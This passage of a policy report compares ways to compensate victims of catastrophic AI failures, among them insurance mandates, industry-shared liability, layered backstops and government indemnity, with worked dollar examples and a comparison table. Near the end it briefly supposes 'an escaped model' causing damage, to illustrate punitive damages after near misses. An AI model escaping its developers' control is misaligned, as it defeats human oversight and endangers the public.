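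The European Parliament came closer in 2020, when it asked for a law requiring operators of high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. The EU never adopted that law and later abandoned a weaker set of AI liability rules. CSIS sees no sign that a think tank's proposal to revive the weaker rules is gaining support. In March 2026, China told its insurers to develop products for AI and other priority industries, backed by a national reserve system. The aim is to speed up the use of AI, and CSIS describes no requirement that developers buy insurance.

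### Liability rules with no money behind them

A legislature can easily make developers liable for more than they can pay. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

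Victims could also claim the full amount from any frontier developer that helped create the model. If a bankrupt company had modified a rich company's model, the rich company might have to pay for everything. But the bill requires no insurance, bond or fund, so if a developer built its model alone and has run out of money, victims would have a stronger legal claim but nothing to collect.

The model bill could even leave some injured people with less. It overrides contract terms that limit a developer's liability, so business customers could claim their full losses. If the developer went bankrupt, the 10,000 businesses in the earlier example would claim $100 billion instead of $1 billion, leaving far less for injured people.

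The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would give some victims a second company to sue. A business that uses a developer's model could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the business might have to stay in the case.

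The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead shield developers from civil liability for catastrophes if they publish certain safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. It was not on Steptoe's August list of enacted laws. If a legislature passed such a shield alongside an insurance mandate, the insurance would pay nothing for the harms the shield covered.

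### Assumptions for the comparison

The other proposals would provide some money toward a developer's liability. To compare them, suppose that a developer causes a loss of $1 billion, $20 billion or $1 trillion, and a court holds it liable for the whole amount. Assume also that lenders and suppliers have already taken everything the developer owned, that everyone else who owes money pays promptly, and that there are no legal costs.

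The richest developers could pay for a $1 billion or $20 billion loss without any scheme, as long as other creditors hadn't already taken the money. The comparison therefore shows what each proposal adds when a developer has failed. The trillion-dollar loss is a sixteenth of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, according to the estimate quoted earlier.

Several of the proposals come from people with a stake in the answer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though Trout states that AIUC did not fund the 2025 study. The AIUC-led report by Trout and colleagues has the conflicts of interest described earlier. Weil is one of that report's 37 authors, and CSIS uses its dollar figures for a backstop. Agreement among Trout, Weil and CSIS is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

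### What three insurance mandates would pay

Trout warns governments against a mandate that would make a wide range of AI developers and users insure against many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million, and let insurers write their own exclusions. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business. If the law let them exclude failures of critical infrastructure or biological attacks, they almost certainly would, and the largest AI companies would meet the requirement through their own captive insurers. After a $1 billion loss, victims would get at most 10 percent of it, and nothing if the cause was excluded.

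The mandate Trout prefers would apply only to the few frontier developers and to named catastrophic harms. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. The insurer couldn't exclude infrastructure failures, biological or nuclear harms, or failures that spread because so many people use AI agents. A $2 billion policy would pay a $1 billion loss in full and a tenth of a $20 billion loss.

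Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer $2 billion of cover willingly. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover through a pool if the developers didn't. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so it should cost less than the pool. At the prices Trout heard from insurers, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

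Much of a mutual's money would come from the developers. If five of them put in $400 million each, the mutual could pay one $2 billion claim, and four-fifths of the payment would come from companies that had not caused the accident. It could not pay a second claim that year unless it had bought reinsurance.

Most leading developers can pay $1 billion themselves. Victims need this mandate most when a company can't pay that much, but those companies are often too small for it to cover. Extending it to them unchanged wouldn't work. The AI developer Cohere had annualised revenue of about $100 million in May 2025, less than the lowest likely premium. Trout suggests that, if smaller developers had to insure too, the required coverage could rise with their level of activity.

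Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their own auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient. Weil would give that role to insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a developer. Each policy would cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a big change such as a new frontier training run. Company-wide coverage would help victims, because some current AI policies pay only for harm caused by models named in the policy.

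Weil wants developers to insure only the "insurable layer", the harm that private capital can pay for, but gives no dollar figure for it. Trout expects insurers to stop selling coverage above $500 million. If the insurable layer ends there, insurance would pay half of a $1 billion loss and 2.5 percent of a $20 billion loss. Weil would use shared liability and public money for anything above the insurable layer.

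### Sending the bill to other developers

Friedman would divide a failed developer's unpaid damages among the rest of the industry according to each company's risk, using measures such as computing power and AI revenue. If the four other developers' shares were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, a $20 billion loss would cost them $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. Victims would receive the full $20 billion if those companies had the money.

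The law would have to specify when these companies start paying. Friedman thinks the cleanest rule is to wait until the developer at fault has run out of its own money, since that gives it the strongest reason to be careful. Victims would do better with a fixed trigger, such as any judgment above $5 billion, because working out what a bankrupt company can pay may take years.

Friedman also suggests that the other developers could lend the money and recover it later from the company at fault. The law should then rank their loans behind the claims of unpaid victims. Otherwise, victims would compete for that company's assets with the developers that were supposed to help them.

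CSIS and the AIUC-led report propose layering private insurance, shared liability and public money, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear power. According to CSIS, the AIUC group's rough figures are $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, then public money for losses above that. With a $20 billion pool, victims of a $20 billion loss would get $500 million from the insurer and $19.5 billion from the pool.

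The pool may collect less than developers owe if they pay into it only after an accident. If five developers owed $4 billion each and the one that caused the accident were bankrupt, the pool would collect $16 billion, leaving victims $3.5 billion short unless the government made up the difference.

CSIS wants Congress to design the backstop now but set its size only when better data on AI losses exist. The law would define in advance which failures count, how large they must be and who certifies them, to avoid years of litigation over whether the backstop applies. That is sensible, but a disaster might happen before Congress sets the size. California's new wildfire account, for example, came too late for victims of the Eaton fire.

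### A government guarantee that developers pay for

Trout would have the government openly act as the insurer of last resort for disasters that private insurers won't cover, and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. Experts, including some who work for the developers, would estimate that risk in a survey.

Developers would have a reason to give low estimates, because these would reduce their fees. The survey would therefore use Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy, but the reward would have to exceed what a developer could save with a low estimate, which might be hundreds of millions of dollars.

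For a trillion-dollar disaster, the fair fee for the whole industry would be $1 billion a year if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, or $10 billion if it is 1 in 100. Experts could easily disagree tenfold about that chance. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while a tenth put it at 25 percent or more.

The proposal would use the fees to help fund safety research rather than build a reserve for victims. Saving them wouldn't help much anyway, since $1 billion a year would take 1,000 years to reach $1 trillion. Victims would rely on the government to borrow the money. Congress approved trillions of dollars of spending during the pandemic, so a payment that large is possible, but Congress would have to choose to make it.

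### What would remain unpaid?

The table shows the share of each loss for which victims would not be compensated. It assumes that the four other developers in Friedman's scheme could pay up to $50 billion each, and that a $500 million insurance policy pays out before the government indemnity does.

| Scheme | Who pays | $1 billion loss | $20 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
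| No requirement, or strict liability alone | Nobody | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trout's broad, shallow mandate | Insurer, $100 million | 90% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| Weil's mandate | Insurer, $500 million | 50% | 97.5% | 99.95% |
| Trout's narrow, deep mandate | Mutual or compulsory pool, $2 billion | 0% | 90% | 99.8% |
| Friedman's shared liability | Other developers, up to $200 billion | 0% | 0% | 80% |
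| Layered backstop | Insurer, $500 million; industry pool, $20 billion; then the government | 0% | 0% | 98% before government money |
| Government indemnity | Insurer, $500 million; then the government | 0% | 0% | 0% if Congress pays in full |

Some rows in the table depend heavily on the amounts assumed, so the table doesn't rank the proposals by merit. Weil's mandate would pay as much as Trout's if its insurable layer turned out to be $2 billion. A $100 billion federal layer, equal to the yearly ceiling in the US terrorism insurance programme, would reduce the layered backstop's shortfall after a $1 trillion loss from 98 percent to 88 percent.

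The differences between the proposals are more reliable at $20 billion. No mandate limited to private insurance comes close to paying that loss, and every scheme that does pay it relies on other AI developers or taxpayers. Governments could combine private insurance with these other sources. Friedman points out that catastrophe insurance would raise the loss at which other developers start to pay, so a $2 billion policy would reduce their bill for a $20 billion loss to $18 billion.

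### Could all the developers fall together?

Shared liability works only if the other companies stay solvent, and an AI catastrophe could hurt them too, as Fukushima hurt Japan's other nuclear companies. If the four other developers could raise only $12 billion between them, 40 percent of a $20 billion loss would go uncompensated, and paying the $12 billion might bankrupt all four.

The best protection is to include companies with other large businesses, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and to bind the parent company as well as any subsidiary that builds the models. The Future of Life Institute's bill has wording for this, which treats a company as a developer if it has day-to-day authority over another firm's AI development but exempts passive investors. Under that rule, Google would be responsible for its own models, but owning shares in Anthropic probably wouldn't make it responsible for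 Anthropic's.

The law also has to specify who pays when a developer can't cover its share. In the example above, if the company with the 40 percent share went bankrupt, victims would lose $8 billion unless the remaining three had to cover it. Requiring that protects victims but makes those three more likely to fail too. Collecting some of the money in advance would help, as would a public backstop above the developers' combined limit.

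### Who gains from a ban on captives?

Trout would stop developers from meeting the $2 billion requirement with pure captives. Trout argues that the largest companies would otherwise insure themselves, leaving too few customers to support an insurance market for smaller rivals. The ban would also put an outsider's money at risk, giving that outsider a reason to monitor the developer.

The objection is that Alphabet can already pay $2 billion, so its victims would gain little from a policy costing $120 million or more a year. The same premium would have little effect on Alphabet but might put a start-up out of business.

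Trout's answer is better on safety and competition than on compensation, since a captive could also protect victims if it held enough safe assets that other creditors couldn't reach. Trout's preferred alternative, an AI mutual, isn't entirely independent either. Trout and colleagues describe it as a kind of group captive, though it at least brings in other companies' money.

### When would a cap cost victims money?

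Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended capping developers' liability for a catastrophe and requiring them to carry insurance. A cap well above what a company could pay would barely reduce what victims received, and Trout thought insurance would cost too much without one. Trout mentioned $200 billion as a level beyond which a much higher cap probably wouldn't make developers more careful.

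That reasoning is already out of date, because Anthropic's roughly $237 billion exceeds that amount. If its model caused $300 billion of harm and it had no other creditors, a $200 billion cap would let it keep about $37 billion that victims could otherwise claim. A cap tied to each developer's assets would avoid this, though insurers would find it harder to plan for.

Under the same paper's proposal, the developer would be the only company that victims could sue. This would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their capital on one policy, but victims could recover less money. At Lac-Mégantic, most of the settlement came from companies that didn't run the train. Trout and colleagues note that under such rules the developer can usually still recover money from its suppliers. But if the developer is bankrupt, victims might have to share that money with its other creditors.

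Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a reason to lobby for lower caps and narrower liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. Trout also cites a study of the major US tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, which found little evidence that insurers had much influence. AI developers would probably side with the insurers, though, and they have much more money than most defendants had then.

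### Would taxpayers end up rescuing the developers?

Some members of Congress already expect AI companies to ask for public money. In October 2026, Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself* described a draft House resolution against bailing them out. The resolution concerns a collapse of the AI market rather than an accident. Its sponsors want Congress to refuse help to failing companies but support the people they harm, a distinction that is also useful for accidents.

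A backstop could follow the same principle by paying victims directly and letting the developer's shareholders lose everything. Japan kept TEPCO in business partly so that it could compensate people, but a government could pay victims of an AI failure through a separate claims office.

The draft resolution wouldn't be binding, and even a law against bailouts couldn't stop a later Congress from approving one. CSIS describes a backstop as costing nothing if no catastrophe occurs, which is true of the payments, but taxpayers would still bear the risk without compensation if developers paid no fee.

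None of these schemes starts with a simple compensation fund. The US has one for oil spills, funded mostly by a flat tax on each barrel. Trout dislikes such funds because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one, and would accept them only alongside strict regulation. The flat rate is a smaller drawback for victims, because the fund can pay them no matter who caused the harm.

An AI fund would still take a long time to fill. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If their revenue stayed at that level and they paid 1 percent of it into a fund, the fund would collect about $1.1 billion a year and take more than 18 years to reach $20 billion. At 10 percent, it would take less than two years, but OpenAI is already losing money.

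### Why no scheme can pay for societal collapse

Every scheme in the table moves money from people who escaped the disaster to people who didn't. If the disaster hurts nearly everyone, too few people are left to pay. A government could promise $100,000 to every household after each had lost $100,000, but it would have to tax or borrow from the same households, or print money, which would make each dollar buy less. The country would still have lost the same homes, factories and workers.

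Payment also needs working courts, banks and records. Weil accepts that some AI disasters are practically impossible to compensate, because they would exceed any insurer's limit, bankrupt any defendant or leave the legal system unable to function. An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can make up for the harm afterwards. It calls instead for licensing and the power to stop dangerous development.

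Trout concedes that the government's fee for the risk of human extinction would really be a tax on dangerous behaviour, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses, sized according to the catastrophe that almost happened. If an escaped model did $10 million of damage but had a 1 percent chance of doing $100 billion, a court might add $1 billion to the award. The extra $1 billion could make the developer more careful, but if it went to the victims of the near miss, the developer would have that much less to pay anyone it injured later.
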